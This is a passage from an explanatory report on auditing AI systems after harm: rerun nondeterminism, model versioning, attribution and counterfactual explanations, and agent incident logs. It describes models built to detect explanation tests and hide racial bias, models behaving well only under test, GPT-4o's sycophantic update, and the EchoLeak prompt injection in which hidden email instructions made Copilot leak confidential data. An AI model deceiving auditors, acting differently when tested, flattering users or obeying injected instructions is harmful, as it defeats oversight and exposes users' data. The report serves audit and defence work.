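### Why the same input can give a different answer

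The hospital's model should return the same score every time because it puts three numbers into a fixed formula. Language models are much harder to rerun, even when nobody has changed them.

One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the computer rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again.
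- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the computer adds 1,000 and 8, and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but a large language model performs so many additions that small rounding differences can still arise. They are usually too small to matter. But when two possible next fragments of text are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

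According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of addition changes between runs mainly because the load on the server changes. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Other users' requests can therefore change the answer to yours, although no information passes between the requests. An investigator can restore the model and the question, but usually can't recreate the server's traffic at the time of the decision.

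Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large language model with downloadable weights. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses text, to zero, so that it always picked the most likely fragment. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times, although in theory all the answers should have been identical.

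All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 fragments. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but a similar split in a medical summary could change the meaning, for example if the two most likely next words were "stable" and "unstable".

The researchers then changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first corrected version took 55, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, another program for running language models, built on this work.

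If a system can seriously hurt people, a delay of this size would often be acceptable in exchange for repeatable answers, but the correction has to be in place before the harm occurs. If a provider switches it on only for the investigation, the model will give the same answer on every rerun, but that answer could differ from the original. In the Feynman test, for example, every rerun might produce "Queens", even if the user had received one of the eight other answers.

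Many systems also add randomness deliberately, because some variety makes the text read better. Recording the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, can help investigators repeat those choices. But the seed doesn't prevent differences caused by server load, and it is useless if the provider has replaced the model.

Finally, the material the system looked up may have changed. If an assistant read a company's refund policy on Monday and the company corrected the policy on Tuesday, a rerun on Wednesday would use the corrected version. Investigators need the text the assistant received on Monday.

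### Finding out which model was running

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the change within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). If someone had been harmed on the second day and an investigator had rerun the conversation a week later, the investigator would have tested a different system under the same name.

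*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models and found that none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's safety documents. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A provider can also alter a system without changing the model, for instance by rewriting the system's standing instructions or adjusting a safety filter.

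Many providers offer dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. They are much better than general names, but still not enough. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The responses carried a code that identifies OpenAI's server configuration. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses to any name.

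These codes don't show that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI hasn't publicly documented exactly what they mean, and some of the variation may only reflect different hardware. But an investigator who finds one in a log can't use it to restore the same configuration. OpenAI has also deprecated the code, meaning developers should stop relying on it, and left it out of its newer interface.

The strongest solution is model version attestation, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's term for a verifiable link between an output and the exact model version, settings and documents used to produce it. The hosting company Replicate already provides part of this by identifying each version with a fingerprint of its contents, and Abraham and Bucknall found that old versions remained available. An investigator who has the fingerprint from the time of the harm can check whether they are testing the same version.

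Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stricter method, in which the model runs inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to that configuration. Any change to the configuration would show up in the accompanying report. But this method is expensive at commercial scale, requires the provider's cooperation, and does not protect against a provider that controls the whole signing system. *AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler addition to existing services, a signature that ties a particular request to a particular response. This could settle a dispute about what the assistant wrote, even if it remains uncertain which model wrote it.

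A customer can test a model's behaviour without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a tester asks a set of questions many times and records only the first fragment of each answer. If the mix of answers is very different from a trusted copy's, the model under test probably isn't the same model. Such tests can't prove that two systems are identical, and a dishonest provider that recognised the questions could prepare for them.

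The tester also needs answers from the original model, and nobody can collect them once that model is gone. An organisation that relies on someone else's model for serious decisions should therefore run such a test regularly and keep the results. It should check its contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms restricted, or could plausibly restrict, independent benchmarking.

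If the provider has retired the model, another company may still offer it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. The other host may use different filters or run the model at lower numerical precision, so a rerun there only approximates the original run.

### The same decision by a different route

An AI agent may reach the same decision twice after taking different steps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks, judging suspicious transactions and dealing with faulty data. Each agent worked on the same case three or eight times, and Khatchadourian counted the cases in which all the runs agreed. Three sets of results show how much depends on what an investigator compares:

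| Agent and task | Same decision | Same tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, suspicious transactions | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, suspicious transactions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 handled a trade with a negative price. It decided to quarantine the record, or set it aside, in all three runs, but it called a tool to alert a human only in the first. An investigator who compared only the decisions would have missed the alert, which could have been the most important part of the run if nobody had noticed the faulty trade in time.

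GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used the same tools in the same order on three suspicious-transaction cases but reached different decisions. The tool names alone don't explain the difference. The agent might have looked up a different customer or received a different answer, but the logs didn't consistently preserve those details.

Some of the agreement may also be artificial. If the testing software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't distinguish defaults from real decisions. Another model, Granite 3.3, scored 100% on both tool comparisons only because it never used a tool.

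These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction between a repeated decision and a repeated process still matters for any agent.

Khatchadourian also distinguishes two ways to rerun an agent. In a live rerun, the agent's tools contact the real databases again, so a different result may come from the agent or from new data. In a controlled replay, the investigator supplies the tools' saved responses instead. That removes the effect of new data, but the agent may make a new request that has no saved response. The investigator has to decide in advance whether to stop the run, return an error or provide a simulated answer in that case, and report that choice with the results.

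An audit after harm should run the controlled replay before any live rerun, because the replay is closer to what happened. A live rerun can be misleading, and it can also be dangerous if the agent still has permission to move money.

### When the reruns disagree

Reruns can provide useful evidence even when they disagree, as long as the investigator does enough of them. Suppose an agent reaches one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Khatchadourian calculates the chance that all k runs agree as 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. That is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, so an investigator who stops after three will usually conclude, wrongly, that the agent always makes the same decision.

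With enough reruns, the investigator can estimate how often the harmful output occurs. If it appears in 30 of 300 reruns, the best estimate is 10%, and the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 14%.

If the harmful output never appears in the reruns, an investigator can still estimate an upper limit on its probability. An output with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n independent reruns. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 300 reruns without the output, an investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 such reruns.

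A small number of reruns can miss a rare answer. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 8 of 1,000 answers, or 0.8%. At that rate, 100 reruns would miss it about 45% of the time, and 300 would miss it about 9% of the time.

Even if reruns put the probability of a harmful answer below 1%, an assistant that answers 50,000 clients a year could still give that answer to almost 500 of them. If a trustworthy log contains the harmful answer, the assistant gave it, however rarely it appears in reruns.

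The calculation holds only if the system and its inputs are the same as on the day of the harm. If the provider has since updated the model, 300 reruns without the output show that the new version rarely produces it, but they provide almost no evidence about what caused the harm. An update during the reruns would mix results from two systems. Investigators should record whatever version information they can get with every run and repeat a few of the earliest tests at the end to check for a change.

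Investigators often learn the most by comparing two sets of reruns that differ in one respect. Suppose a financial assistant recommends a fraudulent product in 240 of 300 reruns when its document store contains a suspicious report, and in 3 of 300 when the report is removed. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, so the report must have made the recommendation much more likely. The firm can then search its logs for every other client whose conversation drew on the same report.

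## Explaining a prediction made by a statistical model

In the hospital case, investigators knew which input to change in the rerun because the log had flagged the lactate value. A credit model may use dozens of inputs, none of them flagged, and then somebody has to work out which ones to suspect.

Two kinds of explanation can help. Attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Separate software usually produces both after the model has made its prediction, so researchers call them post-hoc explanations.

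### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each had contributed. The same formula can divide a model's score among its inputs. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, estimates each input's share for almost any predictive model.

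A share is always a difference from something, so the investigators first need a reference group. Suppose they choose the ward's recent patients, whose average score is 0.34. They give all of these patients a heart rate of 118, leave everything else alone and run the model again. The average rises to 0.42. They do the same for every combination of heart rate (H), lactate (L) and breathing rate (R):

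| Inputs set to the patient's values | None | H | L | R | HL | HR | LR | HLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In the last column, all three values are the patient's own, so the score is 0.30. The shares have to add up to −0.04, the change from 0.34 to 0.30.

The effect of one input depends on which others have already changed. Setting lactate to 1.0 lowers the average by 0.10 if it is the first change and by 0.20 if it is the last, because a normal lactate value lowers the score more in patients with a fast pulse and fast breathing. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

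| Order of changes | Heart rate | Lactate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, L, R | +0.08 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| H, R, L | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| L, H, R | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| L, R, H | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| R, H, L | +0.12 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| R, L, H | +0.04 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| **Average** | **+0.067** | **−0.143** | **+0.037** |

Each row adds up to −0.04, and so do the averages. The general formula for input i in a model with n inputs is:

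share(i) = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S stands for any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in that group, and v is the average score from the first table. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs change before i. For lactate, the calculation is:

(1/3 × −0.10) + (1/6 × −0.14) + (1/6 × −0.12) + (1/3 × −0.20) = −0.143

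The patient's heart rate and breathing rate raised the score, but the lactate value lowered it by more. This result is useful because it would lead an investigator who did not know about the missing test to look at lactate first.

The share of 0.143 is easily misread as the effect of replacing the filled-in value with the true one, which raised the score by 0.25. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this misreading among several that have appeared in published research. Another is to treat a share as a cause of something in the world. The calculation describes how the model responds to lactate and provides no evidence about what made the patient ill.

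### The same score with another reference group

Now suppose the investigators use a reference group whose lactate is always 1.0. The model and the patient are the same as before, but the averages are different:

| Inputs set to the patient's values | None | H | L | R | HL | HR | LR | HLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

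Lactate's share is now zero. Everyone in the group already has a lactate value of 1.0, so setting it to 1.0 changes nothing. Heart rate gets +0.06 and breathing rate +0.04.

A vendor can choose a misleading comparison group in good faith. It might reasonably compare the patient with others who had no lactate result, because they are the most similar cases. But the software filled in 1.0 for all of them, so the comparison hides the fault the audit is meant to find.

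The investigators could also use a single reference case, the same patient with the lactate value that the laboratory measured. That gives a third set of shares:

| Reference | Heart rate | Lactate | Breathing rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ward's recent patients | +0.067 | −0.143 | +0.037 | −0.04 |
| Patients without a lactate result | +0.06 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| This patient with lactate at 4.1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

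All three rows are correct, but each compares the patient's score with a different reference. The top row explains why the patient scored slightly below the ward's average, and the middle row explains why they scored above others who had no lactate result. The audit needs the bottom row, which explains why the patient scored lower than they would have with the real test result. Whoever picks the reference group therefore influences the finding. A vendor could truthfully report that lactate "contributed nothing to the score", and the hospital might then look for the fault elsewhere.

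*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the shares. The choice can even change a share's sign. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a model calculates a score as x₁ − x₂², so an x₂ of 4 takes 16 off a person's score. If x₂ in the reference group is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average deduction is 13, so the person's share for x₂ is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average deduction is 28 and the share is +12. In both cases, a higher x₂ would lower this person's score.

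### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations don't need a reference group. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them to help people understand, contest and alter automated decisions without seeing inside the model. In the hospital case, one such explanation would be: "If the lactate value had been 2.6, the score would have reached 0.40 and the software would have sent an alert."

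A family can understand this sentence without training. Investigators can also use it to work out the margin for error. The laboratory measured 4.1, and the alert would still have gone out if that result had been too high by as much as 1.5.

But many such sentences can be true at once, because each describes only one way of getting the score across the threshold. A much faster heart rate might have triggered the alert, and so might smaller increases in heart rate and lactate together. An alert threshold of 0.30 would also have triggered it, with no change in the patient. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

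Software usually looks for the smallest change, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a fictional example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and is refused a loan. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

- earning €3,000 more and being a man
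- earning €1,000 more, having a permanent job and being a year older

The first has fewer changes, but the second is slightly smaller by a common measure of distance. A lender that wanted to hide its model's use of gender could calculate both, choose the second and then announce that it always uses the distance measure.

The best counterfactual also depends on its purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which is about getting a better result next time, from contestability, which is about whether the decision was right. Advice about income and employment is good recourse because the woman can act on it, but it doesn't help her contest the decision. To do that, she needs to know that gender mattered. An audit after harm examines a past decision, so investigators should search for changes that ought to have made no difference as well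 as those the person could have made.

### A filled-in value looks like a measured one

Neither kind of explanation reveals that the software made up the lactate value. The model received three numbers, and both methods treat 1.0 as the patient's actual lactate value. Someone who saw only the share of −0.143 would naturally conclude that a reassuring blood test had kept the score down. The counterfactual could mislead them in the same way, because "if the lactate value had been 2.6" suggests that the patient was healthier than those the model flags.

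Investigators could reveal the substitution by applying the methods to the whole scoring software instead of the model alone, and by counting "missing" as a possible value for lactate. They might then get the counterfactual "if the laboratory had returned its result of 4.1 before 03:12, the software would have sent an alert", which is much closer to what went wrong. Anyone who commissions an explanation should therefore specify whether it must cover the rules that prepare the data.

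### Models built to deceive the method

So far, the hospital's vendor has been honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows what a dishonest vendor could do. LIME, another popular attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP also tests artificial cases, which mix values from the person with values from the reference data. Many of these mixtures look unlike any real person, so software can learn to recognise them.

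Slack and colleagues built a model that judged criminal defendants purely by race, rating every African American high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then added a detector for artificial cases. When the detector recognised one, a harmless model answered instead, using a meaningless input that the researchers had invented as a decoy. They did the same with data on crime in US communities and, using gender, with German credit data. The table shows how often the attack moved the top place from race or gender to the decoy, which in the credit data was an ordinary loan input:

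| Data | Cases | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 6,172 | 100% | 84% |
| US communities | 1,994 | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% |

In the attack on SHAP, the detector sometimes mistook real cases for artificial ones, so the disguised model matched the original on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the data. The attack was also less effective with two decoys, removing race from first place in 67% of the defendant cases and 71% of the community cases.

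Later work has partly fixed the problem. Sarpong and Commey recommend testing only realistic combinations of values, which gives a detector less to recognise but requires a second model whose accuracy somebody must also check. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were better at revealing the hidden bias. But the underlying weakness remains. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers proved in 2022 that a provider can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

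A provider may be able to hide an input's importance without disguising the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the same model and changed only how they presented its inputs to SHAP. For one person in a US income dataset, grouping ages into 12 equal ranges moved age from the most important input to the fifth most important. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories, so an auditor would find it hard to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

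An auditor with the decision log could easily have caught the racist model in the 2019 experiment. The model hid its discrimination from the explanation methods, but its real decisions still had to discriminate, and a simple count would have shown that it rated nearly all African Americans high-risk. In this case, a table of outcomes is better evidence than either explanation method.

### When honest methods disagree

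Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to mislead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. With a neural network trained on the data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave opposing rankings, in which inputs near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed even more about text. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP mostly agreed about which regions mattered, but some methods that score individual pixels hardly agreed.

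Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. This is tolerable when a developer wants ideas for improving a model, but in a dispute, each side could hire an expert whose favourite method supported its case.

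Sarpong and Commey have since argued that many of these disagreements are not contradictions, because the methods measure different things. The hospital's shares of −0.143 and zero are an example. Before concluding that two methods contradict each other, an investigator should check that both explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. The investigator should then compare the reference groups and how each method treats an absent input, and measure any sampling error. Only a difference that these checks don't account for needs further explanation.

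SHAP often estimates Shapley shares from samples, because exact shares require a calculation for every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each new input. The sampling error can be large. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases, drawing a new reference sample of 100 people each time. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, with one type of neural network, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the most important input stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of the runs. Explanations could change between runs even when the model's prediction was confident.

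Replacing the random samples with a compact summary of the data made the runs agree much better, but on the credit records their top three inputs usually differed substantially from those calculated with the full data. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

For many models, an auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the shares exactly. The hospital's model has three inputs and so only eight combinations, and a computer can work through all of them for every patient in the reference group. Sarpong and Commey note that a version of SHAP also gives exact shares for models made of decision trees, which are very common in banking and medicine. A vendor has no good reason to offer an estimate when an exact calculation is possible.

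### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues think better calculation cannot solve the main problem, which is that the explainer and the recipient may have opposed interests. They call such settings adversarial, as distinct from cooperative ones, in which everyone wants to understand the model. A bank that has refused someone a loan has little reason to produce an explanation that would help them sue. It can pick whichever combination of explanation method, settings, reference data and even model suits it.

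In their experiments, two models trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom the models agreed. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed one model's decision also changed the decision of another model that had originally agreed with it. A provider could therefore train several equally good models and put into service the one with the most convenient explanations. An outsider would struggle to show that this choice was improper.

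Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, and that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. Their advice about testing is sound, but the lack of a unique reason matters less to an audit than it may seem. Investigators can still determine whether the true lactate value would have triggered an alert, even though there is no single correct way to divide −0.04 among three inputs. They should ask questions with definite answers wherever they can, and use attribution mainly to decide which ones to ask.

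A medical case can move from one setting to the other. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a company that works closely with doctors on software to detect skin cancer, where both sides want the explanations to be helpful. After a death, the same company may face a lawsuit. The hospital can then no longer assume that the company chose the reference group in good faith, even though the software and the staff have not changed.

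Work by Hinns and colleagues in 2026 suggests that this problem is as hard as Bordt and colleagues feared, at least for counterfactual explanations. They simulated a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the model, the code and the provider's stated rule for choosing explanations checked ten cases and found nothing wrong. With 100 cases, the auditor would have found eight in which the stated rule favoured a different explanation from the one given.

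With less access, detection was much harder. Hinns and colleagues compared the secretive search with an honest one in 100 pairs of runs, varying the random choices. In 25 pairs, the secretive search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better. If the auditor saw only the explanations, detection was infeasible under almost all realistic conditions. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, because detecting manipulation afterwards is so unreliable.

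### Models that people can follow directly

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use interpretable models for serious decisions, because explaining opaque ones perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, which serves as the explanation. Nobody has to choose a reference group, and there is no separate explanation to manipulate.

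Suppose the hospital had used an invented points system instead:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart rate above 110 | 1 |
| Breathing rate above 20 | 1 |
| Lactate above 2.0 | 2 |
| **Alert** | **3 or more** |

The patient has two points without the lactate result. A nurse could see at once that the decision depended on the missing test, since the total would be either two or four. The software could have displayed "2 or 4 points, lactate missing", which would have been a good reason to call the laboratory. With the opaque model, an expert needed a log and a rerun to establish the same thing after the patient had been harmed.

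Interpretable models do not make people careful. A screen showing "2 points" and a lactate value of 1.0 could have misled the nurse just as easily. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a hostile provider.

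### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. For data in tables, such as test results or credit histories, the cost often seems to be small:

- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research. Opaque models that combined many decision trees were more accurate, but the penalty for using an interpretable model was limited.
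- *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched XGBoost, a leading opaque method, on two sets of data and came slightly below it on three others. These are its developers' own tests.
- On the leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a broad benchmark for this type of data, opaque neural networks and boosted trees hold the top places. An organisation that needs the last bit of accuracy may therefore have to give up some interpretability.

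*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It did not compare them with opaque models, though it cites an earlier comparison as strong evidence against a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. For tasks that predict a quantity, some methods were consistently better. For tasks that sort cases into two groups, such as "will repay" and "will not repay", no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data did not help predict which would do best.

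That last finding matters in practice because many high-risk decisions sort people into groups. A vendor who has tried one interpretable model and found it inaccurate has little evidence that an opaque model is needed. The vendor should try several, and an auditor can ask to see the results. Billa and colleagues found that models designed to be especially compact took significantly longer to train, but a few extra hours of computing are not a good reason to use an opaque model in a hospital.

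Predictions from images are harder to explain because a pixel means nothing by itself. A list of pixel weights would not be interpretable even if the formula were simple. One approach is to have the network first identify named features, such as an irregular border on a mole, and base its diagnosis only on those. According to *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), such models are often less accurate than the original networks because the named features leave out useful information.

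Another approach compares parts of an image with typical examples that the model has learned. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, reports that several of these models matched opaque ones on their own benchmarks but were more complicated to design and train. Of 22 studies that classified images by disease, 17 provided explanations based on parts or cases. Only 9 of 52 studies of other tasks did, and none of the 27 that outlined structures such as tumours. A hospital could therefore reasonably ask for an interpretable model to sort scans into "suspicious" and "normal", but it may not find one that can outline a tumour.

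Free text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A simple model that adds points for alarming words would add them for "infection" even in "no sign of infection". A more capable model can handle such phrases, but nobody can follow its whole calculation.

Requiring interpretable models everywhere would rule out some useful systems for reading scans and notes. A better rule would require an interpretable model unless the provider can show, on data like the deployer's, that an opaque model is more accurate by a margin that matters to the people affected. Systems can also be partly interpretable. For instance, an opaque model could measure a tumour on a scan, and a points system could combine that measurement with the patient's age and blood tests. A doctor could check the measurement against the scan, and anyone could follow the points system.

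### What an auditor can demand

Where an opaque model is in use, the most valuable safeguard is to settle the explanation procedure before anyone knows which case will end in a dispute. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the output explained, the grouping of inputs, the reference group, the treatment of absent inputs and any random choices. They wrote it for researchers, but most of it would also work as a declaration that a provider deposits with its customer or a regulator. The hospital's might look like this:

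| What to declare | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the explanation covers | Software 5.2 and model 2.1, including the rule for missing tests |
| Inputs | The three measurements, without grouping; "missing" counts as a value |
| Attribution method | Exact Shapley shares |
| Reference group | All patients scored in the previous month whose three values were all measured |
| Extra comparison for filled-in values | The same patient with the later measurement, if there is one |
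| Counterfactuals | Every change to a single input that reaches the alert level |
| Random choices | None |

The entry on counterfactuals requires all the answers of one kind, so the provider can't choose among them. The list could be long for a model with many inputs, but an investigator can sort a long list more easily than guess what someone left off a short one. If the provider later wants to use another reference group, it can present those results next to the declared ones and explain the difference.

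Investigators also need access to the model. At a minimum, they should be able to run the exact version used, on any inputs they choose and as many times as they like, without the provider seeing which cases interest them. They should also get the log of real decisions, since a model may be built to detect tests and produce acceptable results only during them. If they also have the model's files, they can check for a hidden test detector and calculate the shares themselves.

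Finally, an auditor should test whether the explanation is faithful to the model by changing an input that the explanation ranks as important, then one that it ranks as unimportant, and comparing how far the score moves. In the hospital case, this would expose the problem with using patients without lactate results as the reference group. The resulting explanation gives lactate a share of zero, but changing lactate to 4.1 raises the score by 0.25. The replacement values should come from real patients with similar measurements, because a model's response to an impossible patient may reflect only the absence of such patients from its training data.

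Another test is to scramble the learned weights in a copy of the model and explain the same prediction again. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend on what the model has learned. Bordt and colleagues found an example in breast cancer data, where SHAP's explanations for a 96% accurate model were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of model trained on random answers. If the explanation method involves sampling, the auditor should also repeat it and report how much the results vary.

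The auditor can also test the vendor's explanation method on a known fault. An engineer copies the hospital's system and adds a rule, such as one that lowers the score of every patient admitted at a weekend. If the method does not rank the day of admission highly for those patients, the hospital has little reason to trust it to find a real fault. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real fault may be of a different kind, so the engineer should plant several kinds, including a missing value that the software fills in without reporting it.

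## Explaining what a language model or AI agent did

The hospital's model turned three numbers into a score in one calculation, so investigators could change a number and see how the score changed. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it does anything that matters, storing notes for later and sometimes passing work to other agents. If investigators rerun it, it may take different steps. Shapley shares, which worked for three measurements, are much less useful for thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another.

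Unlike the hospital's model, an agent can also write down reasons for its actions. These reasons are usually the easiest evidence to read, so an investigator may be tempted to examine nothing else.

### Three kinds of cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

- **System factors** exist before the agent starts a task. They include its training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
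- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes visible faults in behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

One incident can involve all three. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send a message containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out much of what an investigator would need:

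| Kind of cause | What the public information suggests | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious text or block the leak | Design documents and change logs for Copilot's defences |
| Context | Copilot had access to an inbox containing the attacker's email | The email and all other text that reached the model |
| Cognitive error | The model confused the hidden commands with the user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway | The model's written reasoning and its outputs at each step |

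The right fix depends on which error the model made. If it mistook the commands for the user's request, marking outside text more clearly might help. If it identified the commands as malicious but followed them anyway, it probably needs different training.

### What an agent's log must add

For an agent, auditability means that investigators can reconstruct a whole chain of actions, so its log needs several things that the hospital's record did not:

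- the full text given to the model at each step, including retrieved documents
- every tool call, with its settings, the tool's version and the response
- the state of the tool before and after the call
- changes to the agent's stored memory, and where each new entry came from
- the model's written reasoning, including plans it rejected
- messages between agents

Investigators can easily overlook the state of the tools an agent used. Suppose an agent buys two printers when the user asked for one. The log shows that it added one printer to the shopping cart and paid. If the cart already held a printer from last week, the agent's mistake was failing to check it before paying. Without a record of the cart's contents, the investigator might blame the shop.

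Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, also call for versioned policies, so that a reviewer can see which rules applied at the time. A change log can sometimes reveal a cause quickly, without any study of the model's internal workings. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt.

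When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is in the best position to keep the logs consistent, for example by giving every message about a task the same reference number. The logs may contain passwords and private documents, so they need their own protection.

Organisations should not rely on the model's provider to keep a copy. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. If a bank's customer complains about an agent's action two months later, the bank may have the only record, or there may be none.

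### A share trade based on a false headline

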